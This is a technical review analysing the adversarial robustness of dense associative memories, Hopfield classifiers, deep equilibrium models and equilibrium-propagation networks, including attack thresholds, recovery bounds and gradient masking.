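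Random noise of the same size does far less harm. Replacing half of the entries with random values also halves the overlap with ξ*, but for N = 1,024, the overlap with any particular example is only about N/32. At n = 4, that example's pull is proportional to (1/32)³, or about 0.00003, compared with (1/2)³ = 0.125 in the attack.

Thériault and Tantari checked the formula by simulating students with n = 4, η = 1 and N = 1,024, averaging over 100 student patterns. The formula agreed well with the simulations when the attack used a typical example, and was still a decent approximation when it used the example with the largest overlap with ξ*. Some deviation is expected in the second case because the derivation assumes no overlap. If the example and the pattern have an overlap of 0.2N, the same algebra gives a threshold of 1/4 instead of 1/3 at a load of 1/8, and 3/4 instead of 2/3 at a load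 of 8.

The thesis calls the formula exact, which holds in the limit of infinitely large networks. The simulations support it for one order, one noise level and one network size. The student's energy differs slightly from Krotov and Hopfield's because it leaves out products in which the same neuron appears twice. At n = 4, this replaces m³ in the update, where m is an overlap divided by N, with m(m² − 3/N). The correction is negligible at m = 0.5, but at m = 1/√N it is three times as large as the original term, and signal retrieval depends on overlaps of about this size. Thériault and Tantari therefore limit the comparison with Krotov and Hopfield's networks to qualitative behaviour.

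### The effect of the interaction order

The formula does not imply that a higher order is always safer. If ηα stays fixed while n grows, x approaches 1 and the threshold approaches 1/2 from either side:

| Order | Threshold at ηα = 1/8 | Threshold at ηα = 1 | Threshold at ηα = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 4 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| n = 6 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| n = 10 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| n = 30 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

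A higher order helps a student with too few examples and hurts one with plenty. In practice, however, ηα changes with n because both factors depend on it. Suppose a student with N = 1,024 has 175,000 examples, which give a load of 1 at n = 4 but only 1/256 at n = 6. Thériault and Tantari give η only for n = 4, but extending their calculation to n = 6 gives about 1.77 at the same noise level. The threshold then falls from 0.50 to about 0.27. The higher order helps this attacker by giving more weight to the one example that matches well and less to the thousands that match slightly.

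A higher order lets the student learn from noisier examples. At n = 4, the teacher's temperature can grow in proportion to √N, but the student then needs a number of examples, K, proportional to N³. For N = 1,024, a load K·4!/N³ of 1 means about 45 million examples. This result concerns noise in the training data, so it doesn't show that the student can withstand changes to its input.

The starting state also matters more at higher orders. A classical student in the signal-retrieval phase can find ξ* from a random start. For n of 3 or more, Thériault and Tantari expect the student can only repair a partly corrupted pattern, because a random start can leave it stuck in states unrelated to ξ*.

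### Why prototypes resist this attack

The threshold rises with the load because all the examples help to stabilise ξ*, while the attack uses only one of them. Thériault and Tantari compare the examples to the weights of a trained network and suggest that the same effect may explain why larger networks are often more robust. This is still only an analogy, which they propose to test by checking whether real attacks also use only a few weights.

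Their explanation for the prototype regime is that, in accurate example retrieval, every example is close to ξ*, so pushing the student towards an example pushes it towards the right answer and the attack fails by definition. They connect this to Krotov and Hopfield's observation that adversarial images at large n contain recognisable parts of digits.

But Krotov and Hopfield's attack on the n = 30 network changed the label of nearly every image by pushing it towards prototypes of another class. A teacher with only one pattern has no other class, and Thériault and Tantari acknowledge that describing misclassification more completely would require a teacher with at least two.

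The algebra above is enough for a rough version of that case. Suppose a network stores one prototype for each of two classes, and an attacker replaces a fraction ε of the first prototype's entries with entries of the second. If the prototypes are unrelated, their pulls are proportional to (1 − ε)^(n−1) and ε^(n−1), so the answer changes at ε = 1/2 for every n. Unrelated binary prototypes already agree on about half their entries, so the attacker has to change about a quarter of the entries. With prototypes, the attacker therefore has to move the input towards something recognisable, by a distance that depends on how different the prototypes are.

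### A bound for networks of finite size

Thériault and Tantari's formula holds for infinitely large networks. In the preprint *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory*, Gaikwad (2026) looks for guarantees that hold for a given number of neurons, N. The network stores K binary patterns and updates its neurons one at a time. A sweep is N updates, so each neuron updates once on average. The analysis divides overlaps by N, so a perfect match has an overlap of 1.

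The guarantees rest on two assumptions about the target pattern, the one that the network should restore. The first is separation: if a state has an overlap of at least γ with the target, its overlap with every other pattern stays below a limit that is itself smaller than γ. The second limits the combined interference at each neuron i:

$$\Big|\sum_{\mu\neq\text{target}}\xi_i^{\mu}\,m_\mu^{\,n-1}\Big|\le\Lambda<\gamma^{n-1}$$

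Here m_μ is the state's overlap with pattern μ. The second assumption is necessary because separation alone gives a useless limit when there are many patterns. In one of Gaikwad's networks, with n = 3, N = 500 and K = 1,250, the largest overlap between two patterns is 0.224. If all 1,249 interference terms had size 0.224² and the same sign, they would add up to about 63, while the target contributes only 0.36 at an overlap of 0.6. The actual terms have mixed signs and mostly cancel, which the second assumption takes into account.

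If both assumptions hold, every update of a wrong neuron corrects it and every update of a correct neuron leaves it alone. One sweep that visits every neuron therefore restores the pattern. Gaikwad also considers a weaker case, in which an update corrects a wrong neuron with a probability of at least

$$a=\frac{1}{n}-\frac{2(n-1)K}{N^{n-1}}$$

The expected number of errors then shrinks by at least a factor of about 1 − a with each sweep, so the network needs a number of sweeps proportional to (log N)/a. This is the contraction argument. To include an attacker, Gaikwad lets them flip up to ρN correct neurons before each sweep. If W neurons were wrong before the attack, the number after the sweep is at most

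$$W_{\text{new}}\le(1-a)(W+\rho N)$$

The theorem in the main text guarantees recovery if ρ is below a/2. For n = 3, N = 500 and K = 1,250, a is about 0.313 and the bound is about 0.157, or 78 neurons per sweep.

The proof in the appendix supports less than this. The repeated attacks and repairs settle into a cycle in which ρN/a neurons are wrong just after each attack. To keep the overlap at γ or above, this number must be at most N(1 − γ)/2, so ρ must be at most a(1 − γ)/2. Gaikwad derives this limit and then replaces it with a/2, which does not follow because a/2 is larger. Under the derived limit, ρ can be at most 0.063 at γ = 0.6.

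The appendix also attributes a different formula to the same theorem:

$$\rho^*=\frac{1}{2}\Big(\gamma-\frac{n(n-1)K}{N^{n-1}}\Big)$$

For the same network and γ = 0.6, this gives 0.285, nearly twice the bound in the main text. Gaikwad nevertheless calls it the more conservative of the two.

### Measured thresholds

Gaikwad tested four networks with n = 3. Each trial started from a state with overlap 0.6, in which 20% of the neurons are wrong, and ran for ten rounds of attack and repair. A strong attacker flipped the correct neurons that the network was least able to restore. A weak attacker chose at random among correct neurons that the network was already pushing the wrong way. The measured threshold, the value of ρ at which half of 80 trials succeeded, was the same for both attackers.

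| N | K | Main text, a/2 | Derived condition, a(1 − γ)/2 | Appendix formula | Measured threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,250 | 0.157 | 0.063 | 0.285 | 0.16 |
| 500 | 2,500 | 0.147 | 0.059 | 0.270 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 0.127 | 0.051 | 0.240 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.157 | 0.063 | 0.285 | 0.18 |

The appendix formula is too high in every row, as Gaikwad recognises. The bound in the main text is clearly too high for K = 5,000 at N = 500, where recovery fails in half of the trials at 0.10. The bound looks accurate in the first row but doesn't guarantee recovery there, since the strong attacker won 11% of trials at ρ = 0.14, 16% at 0.15 and 58% at 0.16. Only the derived condition lies below the measured threshold in all four rows. Gaikwad also gives a version of it based on the largest measured overlap between patterns, and its values, from 0.064 to 0.132, are below the thresholds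 too.

The two attackers probably did equally well because the first attack usually determined the outcome. In the first row, an attack with ρ = 0.16 raises the share of wrong neurons from 20% to 36%. In a separate experiment with the same ratio of K to N², networks recovered from random damage about half the time when 40% of the neurons were wrong. The first attack thus takes the state close to the edge of the basin of attraction. Gaikwad also attributes the threshold to this edge rather than to the attacker's strategy.

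The most obvious strategy is Thériault and Tantari's attack, which pushes the state towards one other stored pattern, but neither attacker used it. Starting from an overlap of 0.6, flipping 15% of the neurons towards an unrelated pattern lowers the overlap with the target to 0.3 and raises the overlap with the other pattern from about 0 to 0.3. Flipping any more gives the other pattern the stronger pull. This limit of 0.15 does not depend on N, so the threshold of 0.18 measured at N = 1,000 overstates what the network can withstand.

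The theorem's assumptions exclude this attack. In the network with 1,250 patterns, the closest pair has an overlap of 0.224. Flipping 20% of one pattern's entries towards the other gives a state with an overlap of 0.6 with the original pattern and 0.624 with the other, so separation fails at γ = 0.6. Gaikwad argues that random patterns satisfy the assumptions with high probability, but assumes that the state is independent of the other patterns, and an attacker who knows the patterns can choose a state that depends on them.

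The bound also shrinks as the order grows, since a/2 is always less than 1/(2n). It is below 0.167 at n = 3 and below 0.017 at n = 30. This decline comes from the proof, and the network's actual tolerance may not decline with it. Gaikwad states the rate a without deriving its 1/n term, and under the stronger assumptions every update of a wrong neuron succeeds, whatever the order. The experiments all use n = 3, so they don't show how tolerance changes with order.

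### Capacity against basin size

A network can store more patterns if it has to correct less damage. The classical network shows this tradeoff well below its limit of 0.138N random patterns, where N is the number of neurons. According to work reviewed in *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning*, the stored patterns are the lowest-energy states only up to about 0.05N patterns, or 39 for 784 neurons. Between there and the limit, they are still stable, but other states can have lower energy, and recall depends more on starting close to the right pattern.

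Gaikwad measured the same effect at n = 3 by starting networks from randomly corrupted patterns and averaging over sizes of 200, 400 and 600 neurons. At K/N² = 0.005, the networks recovered the pattern about half of the time when 40% of the neurons were wrong. The error level that allowed this success rate fell to 38% when the number of patterns doubled and to 35% when it doubled again. Larger networks did better at the same ratio. With K/N² = 0.005 and 38% of the neurons wrong, the success rate was 53% for 200 neurons, 88% for 400 and 100% for 600.

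When networks only had to correct 15% damage, they could store many more patterns. A network with N = 500 neurons stored 16,915 patterns, or 0.068N², with a success rate of at least 95%. Mimura and colleagues, whom Gaikwad cites, analyzed infinitely large networks and put the ultimate limit at about 0.089N².

At a starting overlap m, the target's pull is proportional to m^(n−1), while the typical interference grows with the square root of the number of stored patterns, K. The number of patterns the network can handle is therefore proportional to m^(2(n−1))N^(n−1). Starting from an overlap of 0.7 instead of 1 reduces this number to 24% of its maximum at n = 3 and to 12% at n = 4.

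However, a higher order still helps against random damage if the number of patterns stays the same, because N^(n−1) grows so quickly. For random patterns, the signal exceeds one standard deviation of the noise when

$$m^{n-1}>\sqrt{\frac{(2n-3)!!\,K}{N^{n-1}}}$$

With N = 500 and K = 1,250, the starting overlap must exceed 0.35 at n = 3 but only 0.23 at n = 4. These values correspond to random damage of about 33% and 38%. The estimate is conservative because a network can recover even if its first updates leave some neurons wrong.

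Raising the order n suppresses the network's interference noise, but this doesn't hinder an attacker who pushes the state towards another stored pattern, because that attack doesn't rely on the noise. An attacker who starts from an intact pattern must flip a quarter of the neurons to get halfway to an unrelated pattern, whether n is 3 or 30. A higher order can therefore enlarge the basin in most directions without moving its edge in the direction of another memory.

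Similar patterns are harder to distinguish. Gaikwad made a third of the patterns in a 500-neuron network resemble one another by copying about a quarter of their entries from a single pattern. At 20% corruption, the network recovered its target in 98% of trials with 500 stored patterns, but in only 2% with 2,000. When the patterns were unrelated, it succeeded in every trial, even with 12,500 stored.

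### Restoring a pattern and classifying an image

Photographs and digits are related patterns too. Gaikwad converted MNIST digits into patterns of +1 and −1 by comparing each pixel with the image's median brightness. The networks restored the digits in every trial, even with 1,000 digits stored and 45% of the pixels wrong. But the average overlap between two patterns was 0.998, which means they differed by less than one pixel out of 784 on average. A trial counted as a success if 95% of the pixels matched, so restoring the wrong digit would usually have counted too. Gaikwad therefore describes the digits as near-duplicates and does not take the result as evidence of high capacity.

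With ten small greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10 stored, the network recovered the damaged photograph in at least 97% of trials at every level of damage tested. With 100 stored, it succeeded in 53% of trials at both 10% and 30% damage. Less damage did not help because many of the photographs were no longer stable states, so the network would have moved away from them even without an attack.

Classification can be easier than retrieval, because a network that ends at the wrong memory still gives the correct label if that memory belongs to the right class. For example, if a stored photograph of a cat is unstable, the network may move to another photograph of a cat and still label it correctly, even though it failed to recall the original.

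Classifying a new image under attack is harder in other ways than retrieving a stored pattern. Retrieval experiments start from a stored pattern, while a new image matches no memory exactly and may start close to the boundary between two classes. Memories of different classes can also be much more similar than random patterns. Two random patterns of 784 pixels differ at about 392 of them, so an attacker starting from one has to flip about 196 to get halfway to the other. If two digit memories differ at only 100 pixels, 50 flips are enough, or about 6% of the image.

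A count of flipped pixels also cannot replace a perturbation budget, because an attacker who can use shades of grey can reach the same boundary with a smaller L2 perturbation. Flipping 50 pixels between −1 and +1 gives an L2 norm of about 14, while moving all 100 differing pixels halfway gives a norm of 10.

Krotov and Hopfield's classifier updates only its labels, so its pixels have no basin of attraction in which errors could shrink from one sweep to the next. Gaikwad's contraction argument therefore does not apply to the classifier, because it depends on repeatedly correcting the corrupted entries. Thériault and Tantari's comparison of competing pulls is relevant because, as they point out, the label update resembles a student's update.

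## Attacks on classifiers that settle to a stable state

Krotov and Hopfield's digit classifier updates each label neuron only once. Other classifiers repeat their updates until the state stops changing, then take the label from that final state. Settling might correct a small change to an image, as a Hopfield network corrects damage to a stored pattern. It also makes the classifier harder to attack correctly, because the attacker needs a gradient that accounts for many updates. With a poor gradient, an attack can fail even when the classifier is vulnerable, a problem called gradient masking.

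### A general energy for settling networks

Krotov and Hopfield published a general recipe for such networks in 2020. Fanaskov and Oseledets (2025), in *Associative Memory and Dead Neurons*, write it as

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=W g(y)-y+b$$

Here y is the state, W holds the connection weights, b is a constant input and g is the activation function. The recipe requires g to be the gradient of some function L. For ReLUs, L is half the sum of the squares of the positive entries of y. The energy is

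$$E(y)=(y-b)^{\top}g(y)-L(y)-\tfrac12\,g(y)^{\top}W g(y)$$

If W is symmetric, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dE}{dt}=-\Big(\frac{dy}{dt}\Big)^{\!\top}\Lambda\,\frac{dy}{dt},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{\partial g}{\partial y}$$

The energy therefore never rises as long as Λ has no negative eigenvalues. Λ meets this condition, for example, if each neuron has its own activation function and none of these functions decreases.

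A DAM is the special case with two groups of neurons, one for the pattern and one with a neuron for each memory. The memory neurons compute the overlaps, and their activation function sets the steepness. A power of n − 1 gives a DAM of order n, and a softmax gives the modern Hopfield network. With several groups in a chain, the stable states resemble the activations of a multilayer perceptron (a network of fully connected layers) with added feedback connections.

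A classifier that settles to a stable state can receive an image in two ways. The image can be the starting state, after which the network runs without further input, in a landscape that is the same for all images. *Deterministic versus stochastic dynamical classifiers* (Chicchi, Fanelli and colleagues, 2024) presents a digit classifier of this kind, with one neuron per pixel and one planted stable state per digit. The "random adversarial attacks" in its subtitle are random corruption, not changes optimised against the network. Alternatively, the classifier can hold the image fixed as a constant input while the other neurons settle. Each image then creates its own landscape, so an attacker who alters the image changes the landscape and not the starting point.

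### Gradients through repeated updates

Let one update be z_{t+1} = f(z_t, x), where x is the image. If the image is only the starting state, the gradient of the final state is a product with one factor per update:

$$\frac{\partial z_T}{\partial z_0}=J_{T-1}\cdots J_1J_0,\qquad J_t=\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\Big|_{z_t}$$

Near a stable state, updates bring neighbouring states closer together. If every update halves the difference between them, 30 updates multiply the gradient by 0.5³⁰, or about 10⁻⁹. After 150 updates, the factor is so small that single precision rounds it to zero.

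Running more updates can shrink the gradient to almost zero without changing the distance to the decision boundary. For example, a single neuron with the update z ← tanh(2z) settles near +0.96 from any positive start and near −0.96 from any negative start, so the boundary is at zero. For a start at 0.3, the derivative of the state with respect to the start is 1.4 after one update, 0.011 after five and about 4 × 10⁻²² after 30, while the distance to the boundary remains 0.3.

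PGD for an L∞ budget uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small gradient does not by itself defeat it. The attack fails when rounding turns the entries into zeros or noise. An attacker can avoid this by computing the gradient after only a few state updates and then testing the altered image on the full classifier. In the example with one neuron, the gradient after a single update already points the right way.

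If the classifier holds the image fixed, the image acts on the state at every update. Its influence then follows

$$\frac{\partial z_{t+1}}{\partial x}=J_t\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

With J = 0.5 and ∂f/∂x = 1, the gradient approaches 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which is 2. Contraction erases the influence of the starting state but not that of the image. In general, the limit is

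$$\frac{\partial z^*}{\partial x}=(I-J)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

where z* is the fixed point, the state that an update leaves unchanged. An attacker can thus obtain the gradient by unrolling, which means recording all the updates and differentiating through each one, or by solving this equation at the fixed point. The second method needs much less memory, but the equation is valid only if the network has really reached a fixed point.

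### Attacks on deep equilibrium models

Work on deep equilibrium models, which Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced in 2019, showed how much this condition matters. These models replace a stack of layers with a single layer and use a numerical solver to find its fixed point, with the image as a constant input. They generally don't have an energy function, but attackers face the same problem with gradients. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* (Yang, Pang and Liu, 2023) studied them on CIFAR-10, mostly after adversarial training against L∞ changes of up to 8/255.

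In one of the networks, the solver stopped after eight steps. It was still far from a fixed point, since another update would have changed the state by more than 75%. The table shows this network's accuracy under different attacks.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.24% |
| PGD, 10 steps, fixed-point gradient | 79.97% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, fixed-point gradient | 80.10% |
| PGD, 10 steps, unrolled gradient | 37.07% |
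| Square attack, no gradient | 5.95% |

The fixed-point gradient was so misleading that the network was slightly more accurate under attack than on clean images, and running the attack for 990 more steps did not make it more effective. The Square attack, which uses the network's outputs but not its gradients, found an adversarial version close to almost every image.

Another difficulty arises if the classifier takes its label from a state on the way to the fixed point. Yang and colleagues tried this as a defence on a network with 50 solver steps. Its accuracy was 75.25% when they attacked the final state but 12.44% when they used gradients estimated at intermediate states. An attack must therefore target the state that the classifier uses. A standard test suite does not guarantee this. AutoAttack was weaker than ten-step PGD in many of their settings, and they suggest that it overfitted to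 approximate gradients.

Settling alone did not make these models robust. A network with ordinary training had 92.53% accuracy on clean images and 0% under ten-step PGD. Adversarial training brought the models' robustness to about the level of conventional networks of similar size. The lower of the PGD and AutoAttack accuracies was 47.12% for the smaller model, compared with 48.51% for the conventional ResNet-18, and 51.70% for the larger model, compared with 52.19% for a wide ResNet.

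In a follow-up, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations*, the same three researchers and Peng Li argue that adversarial training leaves the intermediate states too loosely controlled (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023). They compute the training loss at randomly chosen intermediate states and adjust the input while the network settles to make its predictions less uncertain. They report that the resulting models are more robust than strong conventional networks. Adjusting the input adds another process for an attacker to differentiate through, so attacks on this defence also need to match its dynamics.

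### Modern Hopfield classifiers under direct attack

*Dynamics of modern Hopfield networks* (Bogakovskaya, Fanaskov and Oseledets, 2026), an empirical study presented at an ICLR workshop, is the most direct test of Hopfield classifiers that settle to a stable state. It uses "modern Hopfield network" broadly, for networks with several kinds of activation function. It creates adversarial examples by projected gradient ascent on the loss, which is the same attack as PGD. Some of the architectures, but not all, were more robust than multilayer perceptrons. Even the robust ones had basins of attraction that were significantly more complex over the whole space than a multilayer perceptron's decision boundaries.

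The abstract gives no datasets, attack budgets or accuracies, so the size of the advantage is unknown. It also does not identify the architectures that did better, or report whether they matched the perceptrons in size and clean accuracy. The result is still enough to reject the general claim that Hopfield dynamics make a classifier robust.

Bogakovskaya and colleagues also found that the activation function changes how a network settles. With bounded functions, whose output cannot exceed a fixed limit, the state moves along a nearly straight line towards a memory vector that belongs to one class. They compare this motion to mean shift, an algorithm that repeatedly moves a point to a weighted average of the data around it. The softmax update of the earlier sections shows the connection. If all memories have the same length, the weight of memory μ is

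$$p_\mu\propto\exp(\beta\,\xi^{\mu}\!\cdot x)\propto\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert x-\xi^{\mu}\rVert^2\Big)$$

so the nearest memories pull hardest. Once a single memory ξ has almost all the weight, the state follows x(t) = ξ + e^{−t}(x(0) − ξ), which is a straight line. When trajectories are this simple, the weights at the start will often predict the final label. An attacker could then target those initial weights and avoid the long product of shrinking factors.

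With rectified activation functions, the dynamics were unstable, and the direction of the state encoded the memory. The equation for dy/dt suggests how this can happen. Suppose that b is zero and that some direction u satisfies W ReLU(u) = λu. A state y = ru then stays on the line through u, and its length obeys

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=(\lambda-1)\,r$$

If λ is 1.5, the state grows to about 150 times its initial length by t = 10 and never settles. Its direction does not change, so a classifier can still read off the class. Steeper activation functions make the growth faster. With a rectified square instead of the ReLU and λ = 1, a state with r = 2 reaches infinite length at t = 0.69, while a state with r below 1 shrinks to zero. Krotov and Hopfield's classifier avoids this by updating its labels only once.

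Growing states can also make gradient-based attacks fail. A gap of 0.1 between two class scores grows to about 15 at t = 10 and about 2,200 at t = 20, by which time a softmax over the scores saturates and the gradient disappears. If the label depends only on the direction of the state, the attacker can scale the state to a fixed length before computing the loss. This restores the gradient without changing any label.

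The findings of complex basins and of robustness are compatible, because an attack with a small budget searches only near each test image, whereas the basins cover all possible states. A network can have wide margins around real digits and many small, intertwined basins elsewhere. Such a network could still give arbitrary labels to inputs unlike its training data, such as the rubbish images in Krotov and Hopfield's experiments.

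Complex boundaries can also cause a gradient attack to miss adversarial examples. The loss may rise towards a local peak inside the correct basin while a small region of another basin lies nearby in a different direction. Projected gradient ascent would then overestimate the margin, and more so for the Hopfield networks than for the perceptrons. Many random restarts and an attack that uses only the predicted labels would test whether the reported advantage holds.

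### Flat regions of the energy

Energy functions can also mislead an attacker. Fanaskov and Oseledets show that the general Krotov–Hopfield energy is exactly constant over large regions. These regions arise from what they call dead neurons, whose input cannot be recovered from their output. A ReLU neuron is dead whenever its input is negative, because its output is then always zero. A sigmoid neuron is effectively dead once rounding makes its output constant. A softmax always has one dead direction, because adding the same number to all its inputs leaves its output unchanged.

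When the state moves along a dead direction, meaning one that leaves the neurons' outputs unchanged, the first two terms of the energy change by equal and opposite amounts and the third stays the same. The total energy is therefore constant. For example, it is the same whether a ReLU neuron's state is −1 or −100. These regions of constant energy extend to infinity, so the energy alone is not enough to determine where in them the stable state lies.

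The network itself still settles. Once the live neurons have reached their stable values, each dead neuron approaches the value

$$y_i^*=\big(Wg(y^*)+b\big)_i$$

exponentially from any starting point in the flat region. If the stable state is in such a region, the whole region belongs to its basin. Dead neurons even tend to make a network more stable. For large random symmetric weights, Fanaskov and Oseledets find that the norm of the connections among the remaining neurons falls by a factor of √(1 − k/N) if k of N neurons are dead, which is about 0.71 when half of them are.

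A zero gradient in a flat region is therefore not always gradient masking. If the image is the starting state and the live neurons have settled, moving a dead neuron within the region leaves the label unchanged, although the gradient doesn't show where the region ends.

Gradient-based attacks can miss effective changes to the image if it enters as the constant input b. Differentiating the energy gives ∂E/∂b = −g(y), which is zero for an inactive ReLU neuron. If such a neuron has settled at −0.01, raising its input by 0.02 would switch it on, and the change could spread through the network and alter the label. But an attacker using this gradient to lower the energy of a wrong label would leave that input unchanged. Differentiating through the updates doesn't help, because the derivative of the ReLU is also zero there. Replacing the ReLU with a function that has a small slope below zero, only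 while computing the gradient, would let the attacker detect the effect.

Fanaskov and Oseledets propose modified dynamics that have the same stable states but whose energies avoid these flat regions. One such energy is half the squared length of Wg(y) − y + b, which measures how far the network is from settling. They suggest that such functions could help shape the basins directly and make memories more robust to attacks. They also call the reassurance an energy offers "often a false comfort", because most systems in this field run only one or a few updates, and the energy then guarantees very little about the result.

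### Networks trained with equilibrium propagation

The most detailed measurements for a settling network of the Hopfield type come from Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024), in *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* They tested convolutional networks in which every layer also sends signals back to the layer below. With s^ℓ for the state of layer ℓ and the image fixed as s⁰, the function that governs the network is

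$$\Phi=\sum_{\text{conv. layers}} s^{\ell+1}\cdot P\big(w_{\ell+1}\star s^{\ell}\big)+\sum_{\text{other layers}}(s^{\ell+1})^{\top}w_{\ell+1}s^{\ell}$$

where ⋆ is a convolution and P is pooling, which shrinks the result by summarising small patches. The update sets each state to ∂Φ/∂s, so a layer receives input from both of its neighbours. Every term multiplies the activities of two neighbouring layers. The function is therefore quadratic, like the energy of the classical Hopfield network, and has none of the steepness of a large-n DAM.

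The training method comes from *Equilibrium Propagation* (2016), by Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio, which uses the continuous Hopfield network as its main example. The network first settles freely, then settles again while a small extra force nudges its output towards the correct label. In the version that Mansingh and colleagues used, it settles a third time with the force reversed. To update the weight between two neurons, the method multiplies their activities in each nudged state and changes the weight in proportion to the difference between the two products. This requires no separate backward pass through the network.

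Mansingh and colleagues compared this network with an ordinary convolutional network with the same number of layers, a vision transformer (an image classifier built on attention) and adversarially trained convolutional networks. They averaged their results over five training runs and used a 20-step PGD attack. The table shows some of their results for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

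| Classifier | CIFAR-10, clean | PGD, L2 budget 0.31 | PGD, L2 budget 1.00 | CIFAR-100, clean | AutoAttack, L∞ budget 1/255 | AutoAttack, L∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 88% | 31% | 11% | 67% | 38% | 7% |
| Vision transformer | 85% | 48% | 19% | 59% | 35% | 7% |
| Equilibrium propagation | 88% | 63% | 15% | 64% | 51% | 6% |
| Adversarial training, L2 budget 1.00 | 74% | 76% | 52% | 56% | 57% | 26% |

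The settling network lost little or no clean accuracy and was much more robust than the ordinary one at small budgets, but this advantage almost disappeared at the largest budgets. The abstract's claim of robustness comparable to that of adversarially trained networks therefore does not hold for strong gradient attacks. It fits the Square attack better. Under that attack, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the settling network kept 47% accuracy, compared with 55% for the adversarially trained network and 13% for the ordinary one.

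Some of these results may be unreliable. The adversarially trained network was more accurate under weak attacks than on clean images (79% at an L2 budget of 0.07, against 74% on clean images), which suggests that the two tests differed in some other respect. For the settling network on CIFAR-10, the published accuracies under AutoAttack and PGD are identical at all four budgets, even though the budgets are not equivalent. An L∞ change of 1/255 in all 3,072 values of an image has an L2 norm of 0.22, three times the corresponding PGD budget of 0.07. One of the two rows is probably a copying error, so the table above gives the AutoAttack results for CIFAR-100 instead.

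Mansingh and colleagues also report an average over all attacks and strengths. On CIFAR-10, the settling network averages 0.58 and the adversarially trained networks 0.60 and 0.61. The average doesn't measure robustness at a stated distance, because it includes Carlini and Wagner's attack, which has no fixed budget. The settling network did better than the adversarially trained ones on that attack, which narrows the gap in the average.

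### Whether the attacks fitted the dynamics

Mansingh and colleagues' attacks took the settling process into account, unlike many early attacks on deep equilibrium models. They differentiated through the updates and varied the number of updates from 10 to 70. They reasoned that if settling hid the gradient, attacks through more updates would fail more often. Instead, the attacks became stronger and levelled off at about 60 to 70 updates. This is expected of a network that holds its image fixed, because the gradient approaches a limit rather than fading to zero.

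The test rules out a vanishing gradient but is weaker evidence that the attack was near the strongest possible. An attack through ten updates may fail because the network has not settled yet, so the gradient is that of a different classifier. The CIFAR-100 results are a better check. At 8/255, the settling network kept 24% accuracy under the Square attack and 6% under AutoAttack, which adds gradient attacks to the Square attack. The Square test used only 600 images, but the gap suggests that the gradients were useful. In the deep equilibrium model with the faulty gradient, by contrast, the Square attack was by far the strongest.

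The settling network also had the highest accuracy under every type of image corruption in the CIFAR-10 test except reduced contrast. The adversarially trained networks largely lacked this tolerance of natural damage. The adversarial changes to the settling network's images looked more meaningful than those for the other networks. As with the ghost digits at n = 30, however, their appearance does not measure the margin.

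### Settling, feedback or interaction order

High interaction order cannot explain these results, because Φ is quadratic. Mansingh and colleagues attribute the robustness to feedback connections and the stable states they create. The experiment doesn't isolate either cause, because the ordinary network lacked feedback but also learned by backpropagation and included batch normalisation, which rescales the activities in each layer. Any of these differences could have affected the margins. Training the same feedback network by backpropagation through its updates would separate the effect of the architecture from that of the learning rule.

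Deep equilibrium models provide part of the missing comparison. They also settle to a stable state, but after ordinary training they had no robustness to ten-step PGD. However, the equilibrium-propagation network was also close to failure at 8/255 and had an advantage only at smaller budgets. Yang, Pang and Liu's results do not show how an ordinarily trained deep equilibrium model performs at those smaller budgets, so settling could still help against very small changes.

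Mansingh and colleagues suggest that the shape of the basins might explain the robustness. They propose to measure it with an uncertainty exponent α, but leave this for later work. The exponent usually applies to the starting states of a dynamical system. The fraction of starting states whose outcome can be altered by a change of size ε is proportional to ε^α for small ε. If the boundary is smooth, α is 1 and halving ε halves the fraction, while for a very intricate boundary α may be 0.1, and halving ε lowers the fraction by only 7%. In their network, one would have to vary the image instead of the starting state, because the image is fixed while the network settles. The same measurement on the classifiers of Bogakovskaya and colleagues would show whether the complex basins of those classifiers come close to real images or only fill the space between them.

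## Hopfield retrieval modules inside deep networks

A Hopfield layer performs one or a few retrieval steps inside a larger network. Researchers have used such modules to clean damaged images and to repair a classifier's features when the classifier is under attack. Papers on these modules sometimes cite Krotov and Hopfield's 2017 result as evidence that Hopfield energies protect against attackers, although that result concerns a different kind of network.

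### How the claim reached Hopfield layers

Ramsauer and colleagues make the robustness claim in one sentence of their introduction. The sentence before it describes modern Hopfield networks, "also called" DAMs, as networks with an energy based on xⁿ, so the claim concerns the older binary networks. When they introduce their own continuous version, they say it keeps two properties of its predecessors, storage capacity and fast convergence. A blog post on the paper by ml-jku, the code-sharing account of the institute in Linz where most of the team worked, lists the same two. Neither list includes robustness, but a reader can easily assume it carries over because the name "modern Hopfield network" covers both versions.

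Ramsauer and colleagues analysed attention in language models, classified sets of items, compared methods on small datasets and predicted properties of drug molecules, but did not test their own layers against adversarial attacks. In *Robust Auto-associative Memory via Convolutional Restricted Hopfield Networks*, Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2026) describe robustness as one of the aims of DAMs, but write that modern Hopfield networks tolerate noise and corruption only to a limited degree in practice.

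### What changes inside a deep network

The exponential energy does correct small errors under some conditions. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that one update multiplies the distance between the state and the stable state near a memory by at most

$$2\beta K(K-1)M^2\exp\big(-\beta(\Delta-2rM)\big)$$

Here K is the number of memories and M is the length of the longest one. The separation Δ is the memory's overlap with itself minus its largest overlap with any other memory, and r is the larger of the memory's distances to the state and to the stable state. For ten memories of length 1 with Δ = 0.8 and r = 0.1, the limit at β = 50 is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, so one update removes almost all of the error. At β = 0.125, the usual attention setting for vectors with 64 entries, the limit is about 21, which does not guarantee that an update reduces the error. The same factor limits the gradient, so a layer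 with a large β can also cause gradient masking.

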